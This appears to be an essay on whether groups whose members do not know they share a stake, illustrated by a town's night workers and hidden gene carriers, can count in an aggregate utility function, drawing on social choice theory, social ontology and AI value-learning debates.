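# Counting groups unaware of being groups in an aggregate human utility function

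## The question, and two kinds of unawareness

An aggregate utility function ranks outcomes for a whole population by combining its members' utilities or preferences. Economists use such functions to compare taxes or trade policies, and utilitarian philosophers use them to judge which of two states of the world is better. Some people who write about AI want to give one to a machine. The Alignment Forum post *Combining individual preference utility functions* discusses how to merge everyone's utilities into one function "for the whole human population". Readers may take such a function to be a record of what humanity wants.

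Many people reject that reading because they think humanity cannot want anything. In *The Vacuity of the Political "We"*, the economist Pierre Lemieux argues that the "we" in "we as a society" has no scientific meaning. He makes an exception for groups that people join by contract, such as the staff of Ford, and quotes James Buchanan, who wrote in 1954 that only individuals have ends or values. Lemieux returned to the point in February 2025 in *Where we want to go as a society*, an Econlib post about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had used that phrase when speaking of AI. Lemieux answered that a society has no brain or legs and cannot go where it wants.

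The people in Lemieux's examples disagree with one another, but they know what they want. The objection looks stronger for people who do not know they are a group. Suppose a hundred people share a stake in some outcome, but none of them knows that they share it. They have no meetings, no spokesman and no opinion as a group, and perhaps no opinions individually. It is hard to see how "what these people want" could refer to anything, and if it doesn't, they seem to have nothing to contribute to "what humanity wants".

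People who share a stake in some outcome but do not know that they share it form a latent group. Whether an aggregate utility function can include them depends on what a utility is and on exactly what they do not know.

### Preference, utility and interest

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another instead of calling one thing good. Nobody has a ranking for every possible pair of options. Some rankings are missing because the person cannot compare the two options at all, such as the pyramids of Giza and the survival of the giant panda. Others are missing only because she lacks some knowledge or has never thought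 about the matter, and once she learns or thinks more, there may be only one ranking she could reach.

A utility is a number that represents a preference. In the simplest case, the only rule is that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B, so 10 and 8 represent that preference no better than 1,000 and 1. These are called ordinal utilities. Adding them up would be pointless because the total would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

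Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure how much more a person prefers one option to another. Take a woman whose utilities are 10 for water supply A, 8 for supply B and 0 for no piped water. She should be indifferent between having B for certain and taking a gamble with an 80 percent chance of A and a 20 percent chance of no water, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Her choices among gambles fix the relative spacing of her own numbers, but not where her zero lies or how big one unit is, so nobody can tell from them whether her 10 is larger than her neighbour's 10. Kenneth Arrow, whose work in the 1950s shaped modern social choice theory, thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*).

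The word "utility" also has a second use. *Group prioritarianism* points out that some writers use it to mean a function that represents the structure of a person's preferences, while others use it to mean units of real well-being. Well-being concerns a person's interest, which is whatever makes her life go better or worse, whether or not she knows it. The double meaning does a good deal of harm in any argument about people who are ignorant of what affects them. It matters little for someone who knows all the relevant facts and cares mainly about her own life, because her preferences and her interest will usually agree.

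### Adding people up

Social choice theory is the study of how to get from individual inputs to a collective output. Its central object is the aggregation rule, a function that takes one input from each person and returns one result for all of them. Majority rule between two options is an example: write each vote as +1 or −1, add the votes, and the sign of the total gives the decision. The simplest aggregate utility function works in the same way with utilities in place of votes. For an outcome x and a population of n people,

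W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x),

and the outcome with the highest W ranks first. Other versions multiply each person's utility by a weight before adding.

This matters to AI researchers because of value learning, in which an AI system infers its goals from what people say, choose or would want. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the phrase "value learning problem" to Nate Soares. A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes a related three-step process: finding the values that matter in a society, estimating how each member ranks them, and combining the rankings into one that represents everybody.

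The most widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid annotators pick the better of two responses from a language model. Developers then train a reward model to score responses in a way that predicts these picks, and use the scores to train the language model. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), this procedure treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared truth. When annotators actually want different things, the reward model aggregates their preferences, whether or not its developers think of it that way.

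The annotators supply elicited preferences, which are preferences recorded by a vote, a survey or a comparison label. A person's elicited preference can differ from what she would want after learning more, and from what is good for her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that a system serving many people should simply satisfy their aggregate preferences, partly because the sum of what people report may not track their welfare.

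### Unaware of each other, unaware of the stake

A town might have a hundred people who work at night and sleep through the middle of the day. The fire station tests its siren at noon. Each of the hundred hates it but assumes she is the only one, because everyone she knows is awake by then and never mentions it. Nobody complains. These workers are unaware of each other, in that each knows what she wants but not that others want the same. All hundred prefer a silent noon and would say so if asked.

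In another hypothetical case, a hundred people carry a gene variant that no doctor has identified, and a substance harmless to everyone else slowly makes them ill. The carriers are unaware of the stake. They do not know that the substance affects them, so they have formed no preference about that effect. If asked whether they minded it, they would not understand the question.

The carriers are also unaware of each other, because a woman who does not know that something is harming her can hardly know that it harms ninety-nine other people in the same way. The reverse does not hold, since the night workers know what they have at stake but are unaware of each other. A carrier could end up in the same position if a laboratory wrote to tell her what she has at stake, because she might still think that nobody else in town had received a letter.

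A person who is unaware of her stake may still have firm preferences about her options, formed on other grounds. Greaves and Lederman give the case of Ahmed, who wants to take the seven o'clock train and wrongly believes that he must leave the house at six to catch it. He therefore prefers leaving at six to leaving at half past six, although he would otherwise rather stay at home longer. His preference is real, but it is defective by his own standards. A carrier who likes the taste of the water that is making her ill is in a similar position.

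In real cases, the two kinds of ignorance often occur together. The Texas Politics Project's *Unorganized Interests*, a teaching page on lobbying and advocacy, describes groups that form, if at all, only because other people advocate for them. Their members may have much at stake in politics but often do not recognise how much, or do not know what to do about it.

### A town chooses its water

For example, a town of 1,000 people has to choose between two water supplies, A and B. Most residents find A slightly better, but it harms the 100 who carry the undetected variant, and neither they nor anyone else knows this.

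| Residents | Number | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the variant | 900 | 10 | 8 |
| Carriers, who do not know it | 100 | −40 | 8 |

In this example, utilities are stipulated to be comparable between people, so one unit is the same amount of good or harm whoever receives it. A carrier who gets A instead of B loses 48 units, and any other resident gains 2. Arrow would have rejected the stipulation. It is made here so that the old dispute over whether anyone can compare utilities between people doesn't hide the other disputes.

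For the 900, it makes no difference whether the table records preferences or well-being, because their lives go slightly better with A and they prefer A. The carriers' −40 can only be a fact about their well-being, because nothing in any carrier's mind corresponds to it. A carrier who thinks she is an ordinary resident would sincerely put 10 beside A and 8 beside B, like everyone else. Which supply has the higher total depends on whether the carriers' value for A is counted as 10 or −40.

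### Four claims inside one objection

Someone who says that the carriers cannot count toward what the town wants may be making any of four claims. The claims rest on different concepts, and a person can hold one without the others.

The claim closest to the ordinary wording is that there is no group here to have wants. Whether this is true depends on what a group is, and on whether only a group agent can want something. A group agent is organised to form attitudes of its own and act on them, as a company or a court is. If the claim is true, it applies to the night workers as much as to the carriers, since neither set of people has ever acted together. Definitions alone do not decide whether it is true. The encyclopedia entry on preferences allows the holder of a preference to be an individual or a collective. The philosophy paper *Collectivities without Intention* counts people as a collectivity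 when they depend on one another for some shared goal or fundamental interest, "whether or not they acknowledge it themselves".

Another argument is that the members have no relevant preference, so even a function built only from individuals' preferences would have nothing to count. This argument depends on the difference between preference and interest. It doesn't apply to the night workers, who have a hundred preferences about the siren. It has some force for the carriers, but how much depends on whether the relevant preference is the one they have, for A, or the one they would have if they knew about the variant.

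The complaint may instead be a practical one, that nobody can measure what such people want. It then concerns elicited preferences and applies well beyond latent groups. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, lists voting, buying and selling, observed behaviour, surveys and brain imaging as ways to find out what people value, and shows that these methods give different results. An environmentalist who drives fast expresses one preference in a questionnaire and another by driving. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount the future, in which the annual rates ran from −6 percent to infinity, partly because the researchers had used different methods. Latent groups add another difficulty. A survey with a question about the siren would find the night workers at once, but the same survey could ask every carrier about the water and get a hundred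 votes for A.

The remaining claim is that the result depends on arbitrary choices, so that "what the town wants" is really what somebody decided to compute. This claim is about aggregation itself, and if it is true, it would be true even for a population that knew everything. In the town, fully informed residents would vote 900 to 100 for A, while the sum of their utilities favours B. Baum argues that society has no single aggregate view, because whoever designs the procedure must first settle who counts, how to find out their views, and how to combine them. A procedure modelled on elections, for example, would leave out people under 15, who were about a quarter of the people alive when he wrote. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (this Baum is Kevin, not Seth), likewise call the choice of an aggregation procedure a normative decision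 in its own right. *Justice After Identity* (2026) holds that individual preferences do not automatically add up to a coherent collective will.

Lemieux conflates this last claim with the one about groups. He argues from Arrow's theorem that no procedure can combine people's differing preferences consistently while giving each person equal weight, and concludes that the "we" does not exist. That inference requires a premise about what it takes for a "we" to exist.

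## What makes a set of people a group

Social ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies things that arise from people's interactions, such as money, companies and social classes. The encyclopedia entry *Social Ontology* lists some of its questions: whether social groups exist at all, whether a group is distinct from the people in it, and what it would take for a group to believe, intend or act. Anyone who says that the night workers or the carriers are "not a group" takes a position on at least one of these questions. Definitions of a group differ widely in how much organisation they require, from the loosest, which a hundred strangers with blond hair satisfy, to the strictest, which only bodies such as courts and companies satisfy.

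### Shared features and series

On the loosest definition, a group is any set of people who have something in common. *Collectivities without Intention* calls this an aggregate, in a sense unrelated to adding up utilities. Members need not know they belong to one. The night workers and the carriers are aggregates, but so are all the people in town who were born on a Tuesday. A shared legal status may connect people no more than a shared hair colour does. For example, many people could claim a Spanish passport through a parent who emigrated, but some of them have never lived in Spain and have no special interest in it.

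A series requires a little more. In *Critique of Dialectical Reason*, Jean-Paul Sartre (1960) describes people waiting for a bus in the Place Saint-Germain in Paris. They don't talk and mostly don't look at each other, and Sartre calls the queue a "plurality of isolations". Yet they all depend on the 7.49 bus, and more broadly on low fares and a decent bus service. This common interest joins them from outside, without any of them doing anything.

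The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2007), in *Le genre, structure sérielle*, the French translation of her 1994 essay *Gender as Seriality*, borrows the idea of a series to solve a problem in feminist theory. Feminists needed to speak of women as a group, but every list of what women have in common left some women out, and critics showed that such lists tended to describe white, heterosexual, middle-class women. Members of a series need nothing in common beyond having to deal with the same objects, rules and lasting results of past actions. Farmers who each bring maize to market form a series, and their combined supply lowers the price they all get. Young keeps the word "group" for people who recognise one another as engaged in a common project. A bus queue can become a group if the bus fails to come and the passengers start complaining to each other, send somebody to phone the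 company, or share a taxi.

Young also had a political reason for wanting a word for people who are not yet a group in her strict sense. If we see people only as individuals, a disadvantage shared by thousands of people looks like thousands of separate cases, each explained by a bad choice or an unfriendly employer. A night worker makes this mistake when she thinks the siren is just her own bad luck.

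Members of a series do not have to identify with it, but the people in Sartre's and Young's examples do know that there are others. The man in the queue knows that he is one of a number of passengers, and a woman listening to the radio alone at home knows that other people are listening too. The night workers do not know that there are others like them. They still fit the definition, because they all have to deal with the same object, a siren whose timetable suits people who sleep at night, but they are rather unlike the examples. The carriers fit the definition less well, because they differ from the other residents only biologically. All thousand residents drink the same water, so the water supply makes them one series and does not make the hundred carriers a separate one.

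### Quasi-groups

Karl Marx faced a similar difficulty with the French peasants of the 1850s. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* he described millions of families who shared the same conditions and interests but hardly dealt with one another, because each produced most of what it needed, the roads were bad, and nearly everyone was poor. Marx concluded that they were a class in their way of life, but not in the sense that requires common interests to have produced a community, a national association and political organisation.

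The sociologist Morris Ginsberg later called such people a quasi-group. They have no recognisable structure, but they share interests or ways of behaving that may at any time lead them to form a real group. Sociologists of class conflict added a distinction between latent and manifest interests. A latent interest comes with a social position, whatever the person in that position thinks. People who take orders, for example, have a latent interest in changing who gives the orders. The interest becomes manifest once they adopt it as a conscious goal.

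Theodor Geiger, another sociologist, objected that interests are primarily subjective. Saying what is truly good for other people, he argued, would require a scale of values that holds for everyone, and no such scale exists. One answer is that a latent interest is a theoretical device, much like the expectations attached to a job, which an observer can describe before asking any particular teacher or nurse what she wants. That answer concedes a good deal, since it treats the quasi-group as a construction for explaining conflicts rather than a description of its members' minds. Geiger's objection is strong against Marx, who thought he knew that socialism was in the workers' true interest. It is weaker against the claim that slow poisoning is bad for the carriers, which requires no elaborate scale of values.

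A quasi-group becomes organised only if somebody starts the organisation, it has a set of demands, its members can reach each other, and the government allows it. The peasants had no good way of reaching each other. Totalitarian governments forbid opposition groups, however many people would join them. The night workers lack only a founder and a little information, which one letter to the local newspaper might supply, so they are a quasi-group in Ginsberg's full sense. The carriers share an interest, but they could not organise around it until a doctor identified the variant.

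The economist Mancur Olson used the term "latent group" differently. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), a latent group is one so large that no single member's contribution makes a noticeable difference, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Its members may know that they share an interest. Telling the night workers about each other would therefore not necessarily produce a campaign.

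### Definitions that require awareness

Other writers hold that a group exists only if its members think it does. According to *Social collectives*, a collective comes into being when people see themselves as part of a larger set of people who see themselves the same way. This condition is meant to distinguish collectives from swarms. In a mass panic, everyone runs for the same door, but they may not see themselves as part of a collective.

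The philosopher Margaret Gilbert requires more. She uses the term "plural subject" for people who are jointly committed to doing something as a body and have common knowledge of that commitment, which means that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Suppose a researcher writes privately to each of the hundred night workers in the town and tells her that ninety-nine other people hate the siren. All hundred now know that the others exist, but each may believe that she alone received a letter, so the news isn't common knowledge. It would be if they all saw one another hear it at a public meeting. To become a plural subject, they would still have to show that they were ready to act together.

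In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent of any kind has some representation of how things are, has goals, and can act to bring the world closer to those goals. A group agent is a group that meets these conditions. In earlier work, Pettit and David Schweikard described how people might form one by acting jointly to adopt common goals and a procedure for adding new ones, settle on judgments that will guide the group's actions, and decide who will act for it.

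The attitudes of such a body are not simply those of its members. Suppose a court of three judges will find against a defendant only if there was a valid contract and he broke its terms. The first judge accepts both points. The second thinks the contract was valid but that he kept to it. The third thinks he broke the terms but that the contract was never valid. Two of the three judges accept each point, so a court that votes point by point finds against the defendant, although two of its judges think he should win. The verdict is the court's, and it results from the court's procedure.

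How much the members of a group agent must know is less clear. If they form it jointly, as Pettit and Schweikard describe, they have to know a lot about each other's intentions. A less demanding account lets one person set the goals and assign the roles, provided that at least two people let the group's decisions influence their own. List and Pettit accept that a group agent could in principle exist without any joint intention among its members. A spy ring in which each member knows only her own task might qualify, though an organiser would still know the plan.

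Neither set of townspeople comes close to this. They have no procedure and no roles, and nobody acts in their name, so they cannot have duties as a group. It makes no sense to say that the carriers collectively ought to have opposed supply A, because an obligation requires someone who can meet it. Something might still be bad for them as a group, since many beings that have no duties can be harmed.

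### Whether members must know

Families are a difficult case for anyone who thinks the members of a group must be aware of being one. A baby belongs to his family without knowing that it exists, and some people with severe mental disabilities will never know that theirs does. A teenage rebel may understand what a family is and deny that he is part of this one, while still relying on it for food. *Collectivities without Intention* bases its argument on these three examples and extends it to states. A Basque separatist may reject Spain and work against its government, but while he lives there he depends on the same institutions as everyone else for his health and safety.

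Gilbert replies that the people who make up a plural subject can adopt entry rules that count others as members, or can treat them as members for practical purposes, which she calls imputed membership. A tribe's adults can bring in its infants this way. But this power appears to be unlimited. Two girls who found a fan club for the vampire in *Twilight* could declare that all their first cousins belong to it. Gilbert might limit the rule to people unable to join for themselves, but then the girls could still enrol a baby nephew, and the teenage rebel would no longer count as a member of his own family. Such declarations have done harm. In Italy after the Counter-Reformation, some Jewish children were secretly or forcibly baptised as Catholics and separated from parents who would not convert.

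*Collectivities without Intention* proposes that actual dependence, rather than the members' say-so, settles who belongs. The baby, the rebel and the separatist belong because their lives depend on other people's in ways that matter to them. Gilbert's account also faces a charge of circularity, because she wants to explain what a social group is in terms of what individuals think, but an entry rule is already a social arrangement among people who recognise one another as a group.

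These examples show only that some members of a group may be unaware of it, since a family with a baby also contains adults who know that it is a family, and a state with separatists also contains many citizens who accept it. An awareness theorist can concede this and still insist on a core of members who are aware, which the night workers lack.

A better parallel is a village green surrounded by second homes. The owners come on different days, and none of them knows whether any of the others uses the green. Each wants it to be pleasant for her own sake. Any one of them could spoil it by dropping litter, so it stays pleasant only because they all behave well. *Collectivities without Intention* counts the owners as a collectivity for three reasons. Nobody can describe the significance of what each owner does without mentioning the others. Together they keep the green tidy, which none of them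 does alone. And the arrangement would survive if one owner sold her house to someone who also liked a tidy green.

Awareness theorists could answer that this is only a lot of tidy individuals. They could add that defining collectivities by dependence includes too much. By that definition, four men from rival gangs who are washed up on an island form a collectivity even while they are trying to kill each other, because each needs the others' help to survive. A pack of hyenas hunting a lion is also a collectivity. Part of the disagreement is over terminology, however. Gilbert describes people who have bound themselves to one another, which the owners of the second homes plainly have not. *Collectivities without Intention* does not deny that, and it treats social groups as only one kind of collectivity.

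The dependence test excludes people who would merely gain from cooperating. Climbers caught in bad weather are mutually dependent if they can get down only by roping together, but not if each could get down alone a bit more slowly. The test includes people whose goal can be achieved only for all of them or for none, such as women who sought the vote. Silence at noon would also come to all the night workers or none, so they pass the test, unless earplugs would be enough.

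The carriers have no goal concerning the variant, so the argument that they are a group has to rest on their health, which *Collectivities without Intention* treats as a fundamental interest. They count as a collectivity if the public supply is the only water they can get, because a safe public supply reaches all of them or none of them. If each could protect herself by buying bottled water, the hundred carriers would have the same problem but would be no more a collectivity than people with blond hair. The account needs a notion of interests that does not reduce to what people say they want, and the paper acknowledges that it does not provide one. This gap matters less for the carriers than for the rebel who rejects home comforts altogether, because the carriers presumably do want to be healthy and are ignorant only of what their health depends on.

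### Groups assembled by software

Companies now sort people into groups they have never heard of. A profiling system starts with a limited number of recorded features. Two yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody went to festival P and whether they went to festival Q, divide everyone into four groups, and twenty divide them into more than a million. The system then looks for correlations and may predict with 75 percent confidence that people who attended both festivals will attend a third. If the organisers send all of these people the same advertisement, they are treating them as a group, even if the prediction is wrong about many of them. An insurer could likewise offer a better rate to dog owners in Wales, aged 38 to 40, who exercise regularly.

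What one member does can change how a company treats the rest. If some borrowers with a certain profile default, a lender may charge more to everyone who fits it, including people who have not yet applied. The profiles change as the software finds new patterns, and many are based on correlations that no member could guess. *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data. A Literature Review* (Paula Helm, 2016) points out that this defeats the usual legal remedy, because people cannot contest a privacy violation they do not know about.

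Removing people's names from the data does not solve the problem. The fitness app Strava published maps of popular exercise routes made from anonymous records. The maps identified no individual, but they revealed the locations and patrol routes of secret American military bases overseas.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has argued that groups can have a right to privacy of their own. He regards information about a person as part of that person's identity, and he compares taking it without consent to kidnapping. Supporters of group privacy extend this to groups that exist only in a company's software. They argue that such a group has an identity, made up of the rules that sort people into it and the predictions that follow. No single member owns this profile, and every member has many traits that it leaves out. On this view, the group has an interest in the profile that is separate from its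 members' interests, and a company infringes that interest by adding to the profile without consent.

One objection is that such a group cannot consent to anything. Supporters reply that a group can hold rights without being able to act, as long as there is some moral reason to care how others treat it, and that outsiders can work out what it would probably want, such as accurate classification. American law offers two rough precedents. In a class action over a faulty safety harness, the owners of one model of car become a group only when somebody brings the lawsuit. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a court can find a housing or hiring practice unlawful because it falls more heavily on a protected class, even if no member of that class organised to resist it. Some supporters want a power to stop the profiling, but a moderate version of the right would give people oversight of the groups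 they are in, and a weak one would only ask companies to inform them.

Critics answer that this confuses two kinds of privacy. Friends on a trip to Las Vegas may share secrets that they keep from people at home, and a football team in a huddle hides its next play from the other side. It makes sense to say that these groups have privacy, because their members share a secret and have reason to protect it together. Profiling instead threatens people's freedom from inferences about them. A right to be free of all such inferences would be absurd. Smokers could have used it to forbid the research that linked smoking to cancer, and people can't help making some inferences, such as that a neighbour has probably lost his job.

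Even if there is a more limited right, the critics deny that a profiled group could hold it. Philosophers have two main theories of what rights do. According to one, a right protects its holder's interests. The people in a profile have separate interests that happen to be alike, but the group has no further interest of its own. According to the other, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, and people who don't know about each other cannot exercise control together. The critics allow that this can change. Early Facebook turned the name of any band on a user's page into a link to everyone else who had listed it, and fans who found each other that way could go on to form a group of their own.

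The argument from control is the weaker of the two, since babies cannot control anyone's duties either, and most people think babies have rights. The argument from interests is harder to answer. If a company relabels the Welsh dog owners without making any of them worse off, it is hard to say who has been wronged. The class action doesn't help much, because the owners of the faulty cars each have their own claim, and the lawsuit is a convenient way of bringing them all at once. Supporters of group privacy have a stronger case when they say that the law should protect people who cannot know they need protection. That conclusion does not depend on the group having rights of its own.

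An insurer could group the carriers together before doctors do. Its software might detect that customers who live in the town and buy certain remedies make unusually large claims, and might raise their premiums without anyone knowing why. The carriers would then be a group in the insurer's records but still be unaware of it. A phone company could find the night workers more easily, by looking for phones that people stop using at ten in the morning.

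### Which definitions the unaware satisfy

Neither the night workers nor the carriers are a "we" of the contractual kind that Lemieux allowed. Each is a group in the senses that depend on people's circumstances, with some exceptions for the carriers, but not in any of the senses that depend on how people see themselves or what they do together. Whether an aggregate utility function needs a group in any of these senses is a separate question.

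| Sense of "group" | Must members know? | Night workers | Carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who share a feature | No | Yes | Yes |
| Series | No, though in the usual examples they do | Yes | Only as part of the whole town |
| Quasi-group | No | Yes | They share an interest but cannot yet organise around it |
| Mutually dependent people | No | Yes, unless each can escape the noise alone | Yes, unless each can get safe water alone |
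| Profiled group | No | If some software picks them out | If some software picks them out |
| People who see themselves as a group | Yes | No | No |
| Plural subject | Yes, and it must be common knowledge | No | No |
| Group agent | In practice, at least some must | No | No |

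## Whether humanity can be said to want anything

If the council of the town with two water supplies announces that "the town wants A", a critic may call this incoherent because a town has no mind and so cannot want anything. Or the critic may mean that, with a third supply, the residents' combined rankings would run in a circle, so that no supply would come out best. Or the critic may mean that another way of counting would have given B, and that nothing about the town makes either method the right one. People make the same complaints about humanity, often without saying which they mean. Because the complaints rest on different premises, answering one may not answer another.

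### Only minds want things

The complaint about minds can be written out as an argument:

1. Only something with a mind can want anything.
2. Humanity has no mind in addition to the minds of its members.
3. Humanity therefore wants nothing.
4. An aggregate utility function for humanity is supposed to record what humanity wants.
5. Such a function therefore records nothing.

James Buchanan gave the best-known version of this objection in economics, in the 1954 article that Lemieux quotes. He was criticising Kenneth Arrow, who had asked how to combine individual rankings into a "social" ranking and required the result to be orderly, so that it would "reflect rational choice-making". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Buchanan objected that Arrow had transferred the properties of individual choice to collective choice. In a line reprinted in Cafe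 Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Buchanan wrote that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility".

In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) developed the point by treating a group decision as the result of combining people's separate choices under an agreed rule. They argued that unless we think of the group as an organism, we have no reason to expect these results to show any order, or to think that order would be desirable. In their example, someone who votes to hire policemen would presumably vote to hire more if police wages fell. Economists often go further and say that the public demands more government services as national income rises, a step that Buchanan and Tullock thought had led to serious errors. Another voter may want no more policemen, and the number the town hires depends on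 its voting rule.

Premise 1 is too strict if courts and companies can have attitudes of their own, as List and Pettit hold. But that exception doesn't cover humanity, which has no procedure for forming judgments and nobody to act on them. Buchanan also made an exception, for families. In a 1958 passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020) reprints, he rejected the idea of the group as "a sentient being" and named "the individual or the family" as the basic unit of an individualistic society. Yet members of a family may well disagree about money. Perhaps he meant only that economists find it convenient to treat a household as one decision-maker, but then someone else may find it convenient to treat a town that way.

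Still, the argument looks right as far as step 3. Humanity doesn't want things the way a thirsty man wants water. The weak premise is 4, and Amartya Sen's work shows why. His Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), lists "the society prefers this to that" among the judgments that social choice theory tries to derive from people's differing preferences and circumstances, along with judgments about the public interest and aggregate poverty. A poverty rate is a good example because nobody mistakes it for a feeling. A finance minister can compare two budgets by how many people each would leave poor without believing that the country itself feels poor. She can use an aggregate utility function in the same way, to rank outcomes, and then decide whether to follow the ranking. According to The New York Review of Books, much of Sen's book *Rationality and Freedom* replies to critics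 such as Buchanan and the philosopher Robert Nozick, who doubted that a society can be said to choose.

Sen's lecture also helps to show where Buchanan's objection has force. Sen thinks a voting rule is entirely natural for an election or a committee vote, and Buchanan could fairly say that the result is only the output of the rule. But a health official who wants to know which water supply would do the residents more good is asking a different question, and a self-contradictory answer would be useless to her. According to Sen, votes cannot answer her question because they leave out anyone who doesn't vote and do not show how much better or worse off each person would be. His example of the first problem is African Americans, whose interests are poorly represented in national politics because fewer of them take part. Both problems affect latent groups, whose members have never had a reason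 to campaign.

If the function doesn't represent a want, then "what humanity wants" is a figure of speech, and anyone who uses the phrase should explain what they computed. Lemieux points out that hardly anyone with an opinion on where "we as a society" should go thinks society should go somewhere they don't want to go themselves.

### Rankings that run in a circle

A committee of three meets to find a new time for the town's siren test. The options are noon, six in the evening and Sunday morning.

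| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Noon | Evening | Sunday |
| Ben | Evening | Sunday | Noon |
| Cal | Sunday | Noon | Evening |

Ann and Cal prefer noon to evening, Ann and Ben prefer evening to Sunday, and Ben and Cal prefer Sunday to noon. Noon therefore beats evening and evening beats Sunday, yet Sunday beats noon, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785. According to the history *Public Choice* (2024), the economist Duncan Black worked on such votes in the 1940s and was surprised to find that only Condorcet and Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) had studied their logic before him.

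Although each member has a favourite, the committee has none, so the chair can decide the result by choosing the order of the votes. If she puts noon against evening and then the winner against Sunday, Sunday wins. If she starts with evening against Sunday, noon wins in the end, and if she starts with noon against Sunday, evening does. Arrow relied on this problem when he answered Buchanan in the second edition of his book. He now defended the demand for an orderly result by arguing that a choice should not depend on the path taken to it, which doesn't require a group mind.

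Those who conclude from such cases that humanity wants nothing seem to reason as follows:

1. If humanity wants anything, its wants rank the options from better to worse.
2. Such a ranking cannot run in a circle.
3. No acceptable rule for combining people's rankings avoids circles in every case.
4. Humanity therefore wants nothing.

Premise 3 comes from Arrow. Earlier writers had studied particular voting methods, but he listed properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them all. In the form that is now standard, the properties are:

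- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result ranks all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never in a circle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the others prefer.
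- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Where the result puts x relative to y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

Arrow proved that no rule has all five properties when there are more than two options and a finite number of people (at least two).

One common proof applies the committee's pattern of rankings to every possible rule. A set of people is decisive if, for any two options x and y, the result puts x above y whenever everyone in the set prefers x to y. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive. Suppose a decisive set with two or more members is divided into two camps. One camp ranks the siren times as Ann does, the other ranks them as Ben does, and everybody outside the set ranks them as Cal does. Both camps prefer evening to Sunday, so the result must put evening above Sunday. If the result puts noon level with evening or higher, it must also put noon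 above Sunday, which only Ann's camp prefers. If it puts evening above noon, only Ben's camp prefers that. In both cases one camp prevails against everybody else. By independence, that camp would prevail on the same pair however people ranked the third option, and a short further argument extends its power to all pairs. Every decisive set with more than one member therefore contains a smaller decisive set, and repeating the step leads to a single person, who is a dictator.

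The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Cafe Hayek also credits Arrow with proving that no such will exists, immediately after quoting Buchanan. But if Buchanan is right that nobody should expect order from group decisions, then the lack of order isn't evidence against anything, and Arrow's theorem matters only to someone who thinks a social ranking ought to exist. Dropping the demand for internal consistency doesn't avoid the problem, though, because Sen later proved a similar impossibility without it.

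Premise 1 is doubtful as well. A woman might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. People would say that her wants conflict, but hardly anyone would say that she has none. Buchanan and Tullock noted that some tests of individuals counted against the usual assumption that people's preferences contain no such circles. It would be strange to hold humanity to a standard that real people may fail.

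The theorem doesn't apply to the town's choice of water, because there are only two supplies and majority rule has all five properties when there are two options. At present all thousand residents, including the carriers, rank A above B, so any rule that satisfies weak Pareto must choose A. Arrow thought that condition was "not debatable" except for someone who wanted to deny people whatever they want. In the town, that condition is enough to give the carriers the water that harms them. Their problem lies in the rankings that go into the rule, and changing the rule would not fix it while everybody ranks A above B.

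With three or more options, there are two good ways to avoid the circle. One is to stop requiring the rule to work for every possible combination of rankings. Suppose the committee were choosing how loud the siren should be, and each member had a favourite volume and liked other volumes less the further they were from it. Black showed that majority voting then yields a proper ranking if the number of voters is odd, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. Christian List and colleagues found evidence in 2013 that discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to this pattern, but members of a latent group have not met to discuss anything.

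The other escape is to use more information. Arrow rejected comparisons of utility between people and let his rule use only each person's ranking of the options. Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't help unless those feelings can be compared between people. But the comparisons can be quite limited. It is enough to judge who is worse off than whom, even without measuring how much anyone gains or loses. Sen gives the burning of Rome as an example of a rough comparison, since it is easy to believe that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost. Once such comparisons are exact enough to add up, each option has a single total, and ranking options by their totals cannot produce a cycle. Anyone who accepts these comparisons can therefore reject the cyclic objection to an aggregate utility function.

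### More than one answer

An orderly ranking need not be the only one available. In the fully informed town, a vote would favour A and the sum of utilities B, and neither method involves a circle. Thomas Cederborg built an argument on this kind of disagreement in January 2025, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He was writing about proposals for a powerful AI that does what humanity wants, among them coherent extrapolated volition, which would have the AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. His argument can be put in these steps:

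1. An individual already wants things before anyone extrapolates her wishes, and she can object to the result.
2. Billions of people do not amount to something that wants until somebody picks a rule for settling their disagreements, including their disagreements about how to settle disagreements.
3. Different reasonable rules produce "group entities" that want very different things.
4. No earlier want of humanity exists that could show which of these entities is the correct one.
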